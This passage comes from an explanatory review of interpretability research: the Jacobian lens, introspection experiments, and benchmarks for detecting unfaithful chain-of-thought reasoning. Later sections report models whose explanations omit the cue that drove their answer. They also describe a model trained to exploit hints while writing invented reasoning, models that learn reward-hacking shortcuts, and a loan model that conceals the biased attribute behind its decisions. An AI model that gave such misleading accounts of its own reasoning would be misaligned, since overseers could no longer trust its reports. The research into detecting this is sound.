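h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ + remainder,

where no weight a is negative and k is usually at most 25. They call the set of states that such short mixtures can produce the J-space. Any real state then has a J-space part, made of the few words that fit it best, and a remainder.

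The limit of 25 comes from a comparison with random directions. In the median case, about 25 word directions in the middle layers improved the fit more than random ones would. The J-space part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the hidden states, beyond what random directions explain. Most of what the hidden states contain is therefore outside the J-space part, including a lot of grammar and bookkeeping.

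### From eight legs to six

A readout of "spider" shows that the information is present in a form close to words. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one word for another:

1. Choose the concept to remove, such as "spider", and one to insert, such as "ant".
2. Work out how much of each direction the hidden state contains, allowing for any overlap between the two directions.
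3. Exchange the two amounts and leave everything else in the state unchanged.
4. Repeat this at every token over a range of layers, and let the model answer.

If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new state is

h′ = h − 4 · v(spider) + 4 · v(ant).

Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After this swap, it answers 6.

The lens selects directions for their average effect on the output, so we would expect changing them to affect what the model writes. That would explain why the word "ant" became more likely, but not why the model wrote the number of legs on an ant. Some later part of the computation evidently used the inserted animal as input.

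In 50 two-step questions like this one, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the unwritten concept with a randomly chosen one from the same category. The answer implied by the new concept became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In another example, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. The readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger", and swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long".

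These swaps might work only because the direction for "ant" contains a little of the direction for "6", since the two often appear together in ordinary text. Inserting "ant" would then insert part of the answer. To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts (spider and ant) or the answers (8 and 6) over different ranges of layers. If the concept swaps worked only by inserting part of the answer, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. The concept swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, which is consistent with the model first identifying the animal and then retrieving its number of legs.

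### Which part of a concept the model uses

A concept usually leaves more in the hidden state than its word direction. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the hidden states from prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. They used each part in swaps on 90 two-step questions:

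| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap (%) |
|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 60 |
| J-space part of the averaged states | 61 |
| Remainder | 28 |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 6 |

The last two rows suggest that the remainder mostly affects the answer indirectly. Later layers use it to rebuild the concept in the J-space, and the answer comes from there. When the researchers block that route, most of the effect disappears.

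This complicates the use of probes. A probe could identify China very accurately from the remainder, which contains most of the variation. Someone who then changed only what the probe had found might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using the concept, when the model was using it in a smaller part of the same hidden state.

### Two hidden steps in a sum

Gurnee and colleagues also gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answered correctly with 49. To get there step by step, it would need 4 + 17 = 21 and then 21 × 2 = 42. At around layer 71, the top word in the readout was 21. About eight layers later it was 42, and it became 49 only in the final layers.

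To test this order without the lens, the researchers collected hidden states from many sums with known intermediate values and used the differences between their averages to replace one value with another. Replacing 21 changed the answer around layer 71, and replacing 42 changed it around layer 79. The lens showed the two numbers at the same depths.

They repeated the sum on Sonnet 4.5 and swapped word directions. The readout there also contained "doubled". In each case, the answer implied by the swap became the model's first choice:

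| Swap | Implied calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| doubled → tripled | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two rows are especially good evidence for unwritten steps. The researchers inserted 63 both times, but the answer depended on which number 63 replaced. A direction for 63 that only pushed the model towards a particular answer could not produce this pattern.

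Even this short sum was only partly visible. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, and only its result enters. Swapping the 7 made the implied answer more likely, but not the most likely one. The researchers also used the word directions to draw an attribution graph of the sum, and most of the influence on the output passed through unnamed parts.

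A model can also do a hidden calculation while writing unrelated text. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the readout partway through the word "crookedly" showed "nine", then "seven" at later layers, though the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation. When the model also had to concentrate on another subject, such as citrus fruits, the share of trials in which the answer ranked among the readout's top five words at some point in the copied sentence fell from 95 to 72 per cent.

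### Work that bypasses the J-space

A model can use information without drawing on its J-space copy. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in several languages and swapped the language's name in the J-space for another. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French, and its example of a famous author who wrote in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish text.

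"Spanish" appeared in the readout about as often in all these tasks, including those where swapping it made no difference. A word in the readout may therefore play no part in the task.

Conversely, a step can be missing from the readout because the model computes it in another form. To continue a passage with lines of fixed width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke the lines in roughly the right place, but the readout contained no numbers, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the readout, and the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

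The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It hardly affected the model's performance at answering multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text or finding answers in a passage.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing the directions hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written text held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. If so, the model relied partly on the text to reach its answer. The experiment doesn't identify which written steps mattered, and it can't rule out that something missing from the text also influenced the answer.

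### Words, numbers and relations

The lens has one direction for each token, so it can't directly name a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally follow, then averaged the model's hidden states at the ends of those passages to get a direction. Replacing the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer.

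Swaps work better for some kinds of concept than for others. Anthropic's short research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes how swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, the researchers swapped a word in the prompt for another of the same kind, and only 76 of 192 trials gave the implied answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At ordinary strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, swaps between animals rarely succeeded, and swaps between number words failed in all 48.

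The swaps tended to fail when the original word was weak in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a way that doesn't match the directions of the number words. The swaps of 21 and 42 worked, but the model had calculated those values itself, whereas the number words in the failed trials were in the prompt.

A readout also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model has worked out that spiders have eight legs, or that it is comparing a spider with another animal. The appearance of a word also doesn't mean that the model has accepted it. In one experiment, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to bring it into the J-space on most trials, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference.

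This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the lens to catch a copied answer. If "32" appears in the readout after the note "Sam got 32", the model may only have read the note, so the researcher would still need a swap to show that it copied the number.

### Outside tests and commentary

Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, and Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration on open-weight models, so outsiders can try it. The Gemma example in *J-Space* is an independent replication of the readout on a single prompt. It relies on the order in which words appeared, which is weaker evidence than a swap. It still shows that the lens can find an unwritten step in a model far smaller than Anthropic's.

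Much of the outside commentary concerns consciousness. In global workspace theory, which inspired the research, information becomes available for report and deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it from a small shared store to many specialised systems. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see strong evidence that the J-space makes information available in this way, and early signs that the model monitors itself. They also point to differences from the brain, such as the model's lack of sustained activity that feeds back on itself. The swap experiments would be equally good evidence for unwritten steps even if the theory were wrong about people.

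Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, makes a point that matters more for reasoning. Methods like the lens can reveal what a model represents, but they don't by themselves establish which computation produced a particular output. He built small models in which two internal paths lead to the same answer. From an intermediate value z and an input d, they calculate

(5z + d) mod 16,

and the answer is the remainder when that result is divided by 8. With d = 1, a z of 4 gives 5, and the answer is 5. A z of 12 gives 13, and the answer is again 5.

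Belay could replace 4 with 12 without changing the answer, even though he had built the model so that every answer had to pass through z. A researcher who looked only at the final answer would wrongly conclude that the model did not use the value. The same could happen in a swap experiment on a language model, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that a step had no effect. It helps to also check whether the later steps changed.

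### Translators that write sentences

Some methods describe a hidden state in whole phrases, which can express relations that a list of words can't. In the simplest method, the researcher inserts the state into a prompt that asks the same model to explain it. In another, she trains a language model to answer questions about hidden states, using examples with known answers. She can then score it on new examples of the same kind.

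A high score on such questions may overstate what the hidden state contains, because the translator, like a complex probe, may work out the answer itself. The risk is greater with a translator because it is a language model, which can do far more computation than a typical probe.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. Belay credits the method to Fraser-Taliente and co-authors (2026). It consists of two models. The first reads a hidden state and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt state close to the original. One common measure of success is the share of variance explained:

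1 − (squared error of the rebuilt states) / (squared error of always guessing the average state).

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the descriptions were no more use than the average.

This score measures how useful the description is to the second model, not whether it is true. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the first model may learn to invent content, because the second trains alongside it and can learn to use the inventions. For example, the first model might write "the user sounds tired" whenever a token is near the end of a line. The second could then learn to turn that phrase back into the numbers that mark the end of a line. The score would rise even though the hidden state contains nothing about tiredness.

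Their alternative, the oracle lens, is meant to prevent such private codes. They first train a model to convert phrases into directions like those of the template lens, then freeze it. They then use reinforcement learning to train a second model, the oracle, to propose a short list of phrases whose directions add up to something close to the hidden state. Because the conversion is fixed, training the oracle can't give the phrases new meanings.

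On Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explained an average of 31 per cent of the variance after the states were rescaled. Gurnee and colleagues say this is considerably lower than natural language autoencoders achieve, possibly because the oracle lens describes only the J-space. They suspect that the oracle lens invents less than the autoencoders do, but they haven't demonstrated this. Its phrases can be much more specific than single words. When the model read faulty code, one phrase described the mistake ("delete keys while iterating") and another named the error it would cause.

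They also compared the Jacobian lens with natural language autoencoders as tools for an automated investigator. The investigator, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, judged 18 claims about what the same model had represented in six transcripts. A language model scored its answers and evidence out of 10. On four transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoder. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 with the lens, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the autoencoder. The test favoured the autoencoder because the right answers came from an earlier study that had used it. If the autoencoder's output in that study included something false, the investigator would have lost marks for failing to find it with the lens.

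In one disputed case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model answered in Russian. The autoencoder's output indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The lens showed nothing Russian at those tokens. The autoencoder may have detected information that the lens can't, or it may have generated a plausible explanation for the odd reply. To test this, researchers could copy the early hidden states into a message with no Russian associations and check whether the model replies in Russian more often than it does with states copied from another English message.

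## Whether a later explanation draws on the computation that gave the answer

A much simpler way to find out why a model gave an answer is to ask it. Suppose a model reads the triangle question with the note "Sam got 32" under it and answers 32. A user then asks, "Why did you choose 32?" Unlike the steps in a trace, the reply can't have helped produce the 32, because the model writes the reply in new forward passes with the 32 already in the input.

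The explanation could still be accurate, because attention gives the new passes access to the hidden states that led to the 32. But the model could also reread Sam's note and guess that it influenced the answer, as any other reader might, or write out the Pythagorean theorem because that is how people usually justify a perimeter. Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently did something like this when it said it had carried the 1 in 36 + 59.

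### An expert's opinion as a known cause

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Eftekharizadeh tested whether a model's explanation draws on its earlier decision. The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much a cue changed their answers, the models answered every question with and without the opening sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. For the explanation, the prompt continued with "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model wrote up to 48 tokens.

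| Model | Rise in choice of the named option (percentage points) | Explanations that mention the expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 1.37 |

The cue clearly caused many of the answers, but the explanations rarely mentioned it. Longer replies might have mentioned it more often. Eftekharizadeh found eight mentions that the automatic detector had missed, seven of them in sentences that the 48-token limit had cut off just before the word for the expert. The prompt also always asked for reasons for X, so some explanations were for answers the model had not chosen. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7 per cent of cases where it had not followed the advice, compared with 3.1 per cent of cases where it had.

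An explanation that leaves the expert out may still depend on what the expert said, just as a trace can carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. To look for this dependence inside the models, Eftekharizadeh compared each prompt with one in which the expert named a different wrong option, X′. The answer under discussion remained X. Changing the expert's opinion shifts the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. The main measure, Δ, is the effect of an intervention as a share of that shift, so a Δ of 1 means that the intervention had as much effect as rewriting the expert's sentence. The result then has to exceed that of a matched control:

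specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀).

Here I_C is the intervention that should act through the cue, and I₀ is a similar one that carries no information about which option the expert named.

### Components and transported states

Eftekharizadeh searched for a small set of components that carried the cue's effect. While Qwen3-1.7B was answering, 24 of its 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the effect of a similar cue. This was 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers recovered, so the method can find a large effect where one exists. While the model was explaining its answer, the best 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much as the random ones on one group of questions. On another group the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had set in advance. The model may simply need these components to write fluent text.

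The next test patched states from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that produced the explanation. States from a run with the same cue gave a Δ of 0.194, which looks like a substantial transfer. But states from a run where the expert had named X′ gave 0.189. Eftekharizadeh splits such results into two parts:

generic part = (Δ_X + Δ_X′) / 2

cue-specific part = (Δ_X′ − Δ_X) / 2.

With these numbers, the generic part is about 0.19 and the cue-specific part is −0.0025. The patch had an effect, but what the expert had said made almost no difference to it. Most of the effect came from a misalignment that put states from the expert's sentence onto words in the question. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length, the difference between the two sources was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. This test used only 40 questions.

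### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

The most targeted test was a search for directions in the hidden state that represent the option the expert named. For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer under each version of the cue, and subtracted one from the other. This removes most of what is specific to the question and leaves the difference between, for example, "the expert chose B" and "the expert chose D". Fitting these differences across many questions gives an estimated direction for each option. On questions not used in the fit, these directions explained 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in the differences, so the cue was very easy to recover.

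The intervention either erased the part of the state along the direction from B to D or replaced it with the value from the run where the expert chose D. It had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. Replacement had a detectable effect in Qwen3-8B, but it was only about 0.01% of the shift from rewriting the cue. The strongest effect, a Δ of 0.0028, came from erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B.

Eftekharizadeh compared this with two controls. The first was a random direction that matched the typical spread of the model's hidden states. The cue direction clearly had more effect. The second came from the same fitting procedure, but with the labels scrambled separately for each question, so a change from B to D might be entered as a change from F to A. The differences between hidden states stay the same, but the fitted directions no longer correspond to the right options.

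Erasing the scrambled directions, with edits of similar size, gave an average Δ of about 0.0019 over three repetitions, which ranged from 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect. Specificity was therefore about 0.0028 − 0.0019 = 0.0009. The rule fixed before the test required the control to produce less than half of the original effect, even at the upper end of the control's confidence interval, so the result failed. If the random direction had been the only control, the result would have looked like good evidence of causal use.

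This control may be too strict. A scrambled direction is still a mixture of real differences between states for different cues, so erasing it probably also removes some information about the expert's choice. A model that uses the cue could then fail the test. Even so, in two of the three repetitions the effect still exceeded that of the scrambled direction by an amount distinguishable from zero.

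### One pass and several open routes

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the other three, met the criterion when the intervention replaced the cue's value. The Δ was only 0.00047, but it exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. However, the edit to the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit to the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the edit to the random one. The scrambled direction still produced 16 to 23 per cent of the effect. If effects grow in proportion to the edit, the scrambled direction would have produced roughly half of the effect with an equal edit, which is close to the limit.

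In all the tests, when the expert's choice changes from X to X′, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer that the model has to explain. An effect on the explanation could therefore come from this disagreement rather than from which option the expert chose.

Under Eftekharizadeh's asymmetric rule, these failures leave causal use "not established" but don't rule it out. The direction test changed one token's state, at a layer chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The explanation could have used states at other tokens, a nonlinear encoding, or a pattern of attention that these edits left intact. The expert's sentence also stayed in the prompt, so the model could read it again while explaining. A bias learned in training might behave differently, since the prompt would not contain it.

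### Planting a thought

Lindsey (2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*) put the cause directly into the hidden states, where the model couldn't read it from the prompt. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden state after a request to talk about a word such as "bread", subtracted the average state for other words, and added the resulting direction to the model's states. This method is called concept injection. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model replied coherently, reported an injection before it wrote the word, and named the right concept. The required order rules out reports based on the word appearing in the model's own text.

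At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. The injections didn't simply make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, because it didn't say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Random directions led to reports in 9 of 100 trials, and only at a much greater strength. The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a lot. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

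Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the direction for bread into the states before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same both times, so the model's later report depended on earlier hidden states. Eftekharizadeh failed to establish this kind of dependence, but Lindsey used a much more capable model and a stronger intervention.

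### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of usable replies and named the right concept in up to 13.9 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the maximums were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but with only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

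The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen's wrong guess was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. Even when a model names the concept correctly, the injection may have made it more likely to write that word.

The injections also made Qwen agree with absurd statements. At one layer and strength, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injection more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection, so its reports at those layers are not evidence of self-access.

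Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even reliable detection of injected concepts would not show that a model monitors its own states. A simple rule could pass the test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state grew too large. They therefore added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues could not run this control on Lindsey's models because outsiders cannot access those models' internals.

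Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict a label that researchers computed from its hidden states. Classifiers that received only the input embeddings did as well as the models, so the labels could be predicted without later hidden states. In another control, they used scrambled labels to define the hidden-state direction, which removed its connection with the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

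*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects injected concepts. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". The model names the concept mostly through other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results. Before its training as an assistant, the model reported an injection in 42.3 per cent of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. The assistant version detected 10.8 per cent of injections and gave no false alarms. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised its detection rate to 63.8 per cent and its false-alarm rate to 7.3 per cent, so a model's denial that it detects anything may partly be a habit learned in training.

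This circuit is more complicated than Singh's rule, but it still seems to detect disturbances. The expert's opinion in Eftekharizadeh's prompts is ordinary text and does not disturb the model in the same way. A mechanism that detects injections may therefore not help the model report why it chose X.

### Training models to explain themselves

A model that mentions the expert may only be making the same guess an outsider would make from the prompt. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection in a way that excludes such guesses. A process counts as introspection if it gives more reliable information about internal states than any process available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models that reasoned about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output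 is, met a looser definition but not this one.

*Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues, made a similar comparison for behaviour, testing whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. The first model did better, as Singh and colleagues recount, but it had been trained for the task and could have succeeded by working out what it would answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models also have privileged access to their own behaviour, though good performance by one model or on one task does not readily carry over to others.

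In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about their own internals, using tens of thousands of examples produced with existing interpretability methods. The examples covered what a feature encodes, how internal states affect one another, and which input tokens influenced an output. The trained models could answer new questions to some extent. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This comparison controls for what an outsider could learn from the same examples. Li and colleagues attribute part of the models' success to privileged access to their own internals.

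Questions about influential tokens come closest to the case of the expert. A model trained this way might learn to report that it would have answered differently without the expert's sentence. But the answers it is trained to give come from the interpretability methods, so it could learn those methods' mistakes too.

A trained model may also report what usually influences its decisions, without drawing on the computation behind the decision at hand. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Plunkett and co-authors, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. The models then reported these weights accurately, with strong controls against guessing them from the input. The reports could come from stored knowledge of the weights, which would help a model explain typical decisions but might not reveal that an unusual cue had changed a particular answer.

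### Marking text with an internal state

Belay proposes a way to get evidence about a computation without relying on the model's own account. In this approach, software records an internal state and marks the generated text accordingly. The tests used the small arithmetic models described earlier, in which two different values of z can lead to the same answer:

1. Software records which of 16 possible values of z the model used and adds a code made with a secret key, so that a verifier can detect any change to the record.
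2. A generator writes a short report from a fixed template with 24 variable words. It chooses each from eight alternatives, such as "here", "now" and "presently", and slightly favours four of them. Which four it favours depends on z.
3. A detector compares the words in eight such reports with the patterns for all 16 values of z and accepts the best match if its score is high enough.

Belay ran each prompt once normally and once with z replaced by the value that gives the same answer. The detector identified the right value in both runs for all 128 pairs in a public test and all 128 pairs in a set that had stayed sealed until then. The result held for both a simple network with 12,648 parameters and a transformer with 546,088 parameters.

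The numbers in the reports, including the stated value of z, were the same in both runs of a pair. At least one report therefore stated a value the model had not used, and only the wording of that report reflected the value the model had used.

Anyone who checks the text this way has to trust the recording software and the secret keys. Belay notes that a separate authenticated record, where one can be stored, would be simpler and stronger than a mark in the text. The mark might also not survive paraphrasing, which the experiments didn't test.

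Belay had trained these models to compute z. Three other transformers learned only to give the right answer, and did so perfectly. Belay probed one of them at 20 locations, and no linear probe recovered z well enough. The best was right 23.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for random guessing. To use the method on a language model, researchers would first have to find or create a hidden state whose meaning they know and on which the answer depends.

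## Comparing detectors on labelled reasoning

To test a detector of unfaithful reasoning, researchers need traces they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. Whether a trace is faithful depends on the computation behind the text, and researchers can't check this directly because the methods for reading that computation are the ones being tested. *SIFT* (2026), which proposes its own detector, mentions two substitutes. Experts can judge each trace by reading it, or researchers can construct cases where they know what caused the answer, for instance by planting a decisive hint that the trace leaves out.

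### Labels from readers

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses labels from expert readers. Its dataset has over 1,000 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered logic questions (LogiQA), algebra problems (AQuA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and the biomedical questions from a very hard exam (HLE-Bio).

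Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the traces separately, then discussed every case where they disagreed or were unsure. They then checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's κ between 0.81 and 0.97, but discussing and discarding cases would have raised it.

The experts looked for eight signs of unfaithfulness. Four suggest that the model had already chosen its answer, such as arguing at length for one option and barely considering the others. The other four are breaks in the reasoning, such as a skipped step, which was the most common sign (24 per cent). The experts had instructions not to penalise errors as such, but they still labelled 52 per cent of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23 per cent of those with right answers.

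These signs are only loosely related to what happened inside the model. A model that reverses its written conclusion without explanation may have changed its answer internally at the same moment, so the trace would be accurate. A model that skips a step in writing may have computed it in its hidden states. A reader would also label the triangle trace faithful, although its total of 30 was copied. Some labels are hard to understand even as judgements about the text. One trace explains that "coma" comes from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes, correctly, that it never stood for a phrase. The experts marked it unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning, although it seems consistent throughout.

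Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether the signs match the model's actual decision process. Anyone who reuses the labels should also check the codes. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) re-analyses what appears to be the same dataset and reports that the documented meanings of four codes did not match the data; the labels themselves were not the problem.

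### Eleven methods on the same traces

Shen and colleagues scored eleven methods against these labels. Two were baselines: random guessing and a measure of how fluent the text is. Five altered the trace or the question and treated an unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. Two used the model's output probabilities. The last two used another language model to read the trace, either to look for errors in each step or to judge the faithfulness of the whole trace.

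The main score was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The language model that judged whole traces did best in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. This mostly shows that a language model can apply the experts' criteria, because its prompt defined faithfulness in much the same way as the experts' instructions and it read the same text they did. Inserting mistakes worked fairly well for Llama's algebra (an F1 of 66.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect), where each step tends to depend on the one before. It worked less well where the steps were less dependent on each other.

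Random guessing should have a κ of 0, but its measured values ranged from −0.21 to 0.07, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two methods on one model and dataset could be due to chance.

Shen and colleagues conclude that knowledge-heavy questions are harder for detectors. They argue that flaws in such reasoning are less obvious, even to people, and that altering a step often changes a peripheral detail. But the best method, the whole-trace judge, doesn't follow this trend. It averaged 60 on HLE-Bio and 59 on algebra, and its highest single score (79.2) was on Llama's HLE-Bio traces.

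They also found that stronger models were harder, and suggest that these models write more convincing but misleading traces. On AQuA, the whole-trace judge scored as follows:

| Model | F1, random guessing | F1, judge | κ, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 67.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.7 | 73.3 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.1 | 54.5 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6 | 41.6 | 0.45 |

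Random guessing also had a much lower F1 on the stronger models, and convincing prose can't explain that. If a share q of the traces is unfaithful, flagging half of all traces at random gives a precision of q and a recall of 0.5. F1 is then q / (q + 0.5), which is 37.5 per cent when q is 30 per cent and 10.7 per cent when q is 6 per cent. The stronger models evidently had fewer unfaithful traces on AQuA, and this alone lowers F1. The judge's κ fell too, so there may be a real difference on algebra. On LogiQA, however, its κ was higher for GPT-4o-mini (0.59) than for either of the small models.

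Labels made from text may also put internal methods at a disadvantage. If a circuit exposed a cause that was not visible in the text, the detection would be scored as a false alarm. CIE-Scorer, the circuit-based detector that Shen and colleagues later trained on these labels, reached an F1 of 60.8 on Llama's LogiQA traces. The whole-trace judge had scored 77.7 on the same traces, but the CIE-Scorer paper leaves that judge out of its comparison.

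### A model trained to hide its hints

Researchers can label reasoning without relying on readers by training a model to be unfaithful. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to exploit hints in multiple-choice prompts while writing invented reasoning. The model answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without them, and never mentioned a hint. So it needed the hint to answer correctly on at least 60 per cent of the questions.

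Singhal and Kumar then looked for the change inside the model. They used cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, a public set of interpretability tools, that had been trained to imitate the original Gemma. Where these transcoders fail to reproduce the retrained model's activations, the retraining presumably added something new. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that were inactive in the original model were active in the retrained model on every prompt they tested. The pattern of failures was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (a correlation of 0.971), which they take as proof that the model conceals hints by a mechanism that does not depend on their content.

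The correlation doesn't prove that, because reinforcement learning also changes harmless things, such as answer format, and these changes would look alike whether the hint was right or wrong. Singhal and Kumar report that the hint-specific signal was about a tenth of the total change, and that the transcoders couldn't distinguish hint reading from format changes. They could isolate the concealment by comparing the model with one trained the same way but without hints. A transcoder may also reach the same output as the original layer by a different mechanism, as Olah (2025) describes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. A transcoder's failures show that an activation is unfamiliar, but not what the model is computing.

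Researchers often call a model trained to have a known fault a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. *How to train your model organism* (2026) warns that this training can leave an obvious signature in the activations, which gives methods that use activations an unfair advantage. It proposes two checks. A classifier should do no better than chance at telling the organism's traces from the original model's, and the average difference between the two models' activations should not reveal what the training was for. Two new features that are active on every prompt look like such a signature. A detector could find them and still miss a model that had learned during ordinary training to hide hints.

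Other trained cases come closer to that. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), researchers trained models in environments with exploitable flaws until they earned more reward than a model trained without the flaws, so the models had to discover the shortcuts themselves. *Do models say what they learn?*, which its authors call incomplete, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to make biased loan decisions, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model's reasoning rarely mentioned the attribute that determined its decision.

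### Reading a trace with the Jacobian lens

VERITAS, a detector that Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, applies the Jacobian lens to whole traces. It works like this:

1. An open model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 4B, reads the question and the finished trace in one forward pass. Software saves its hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses.
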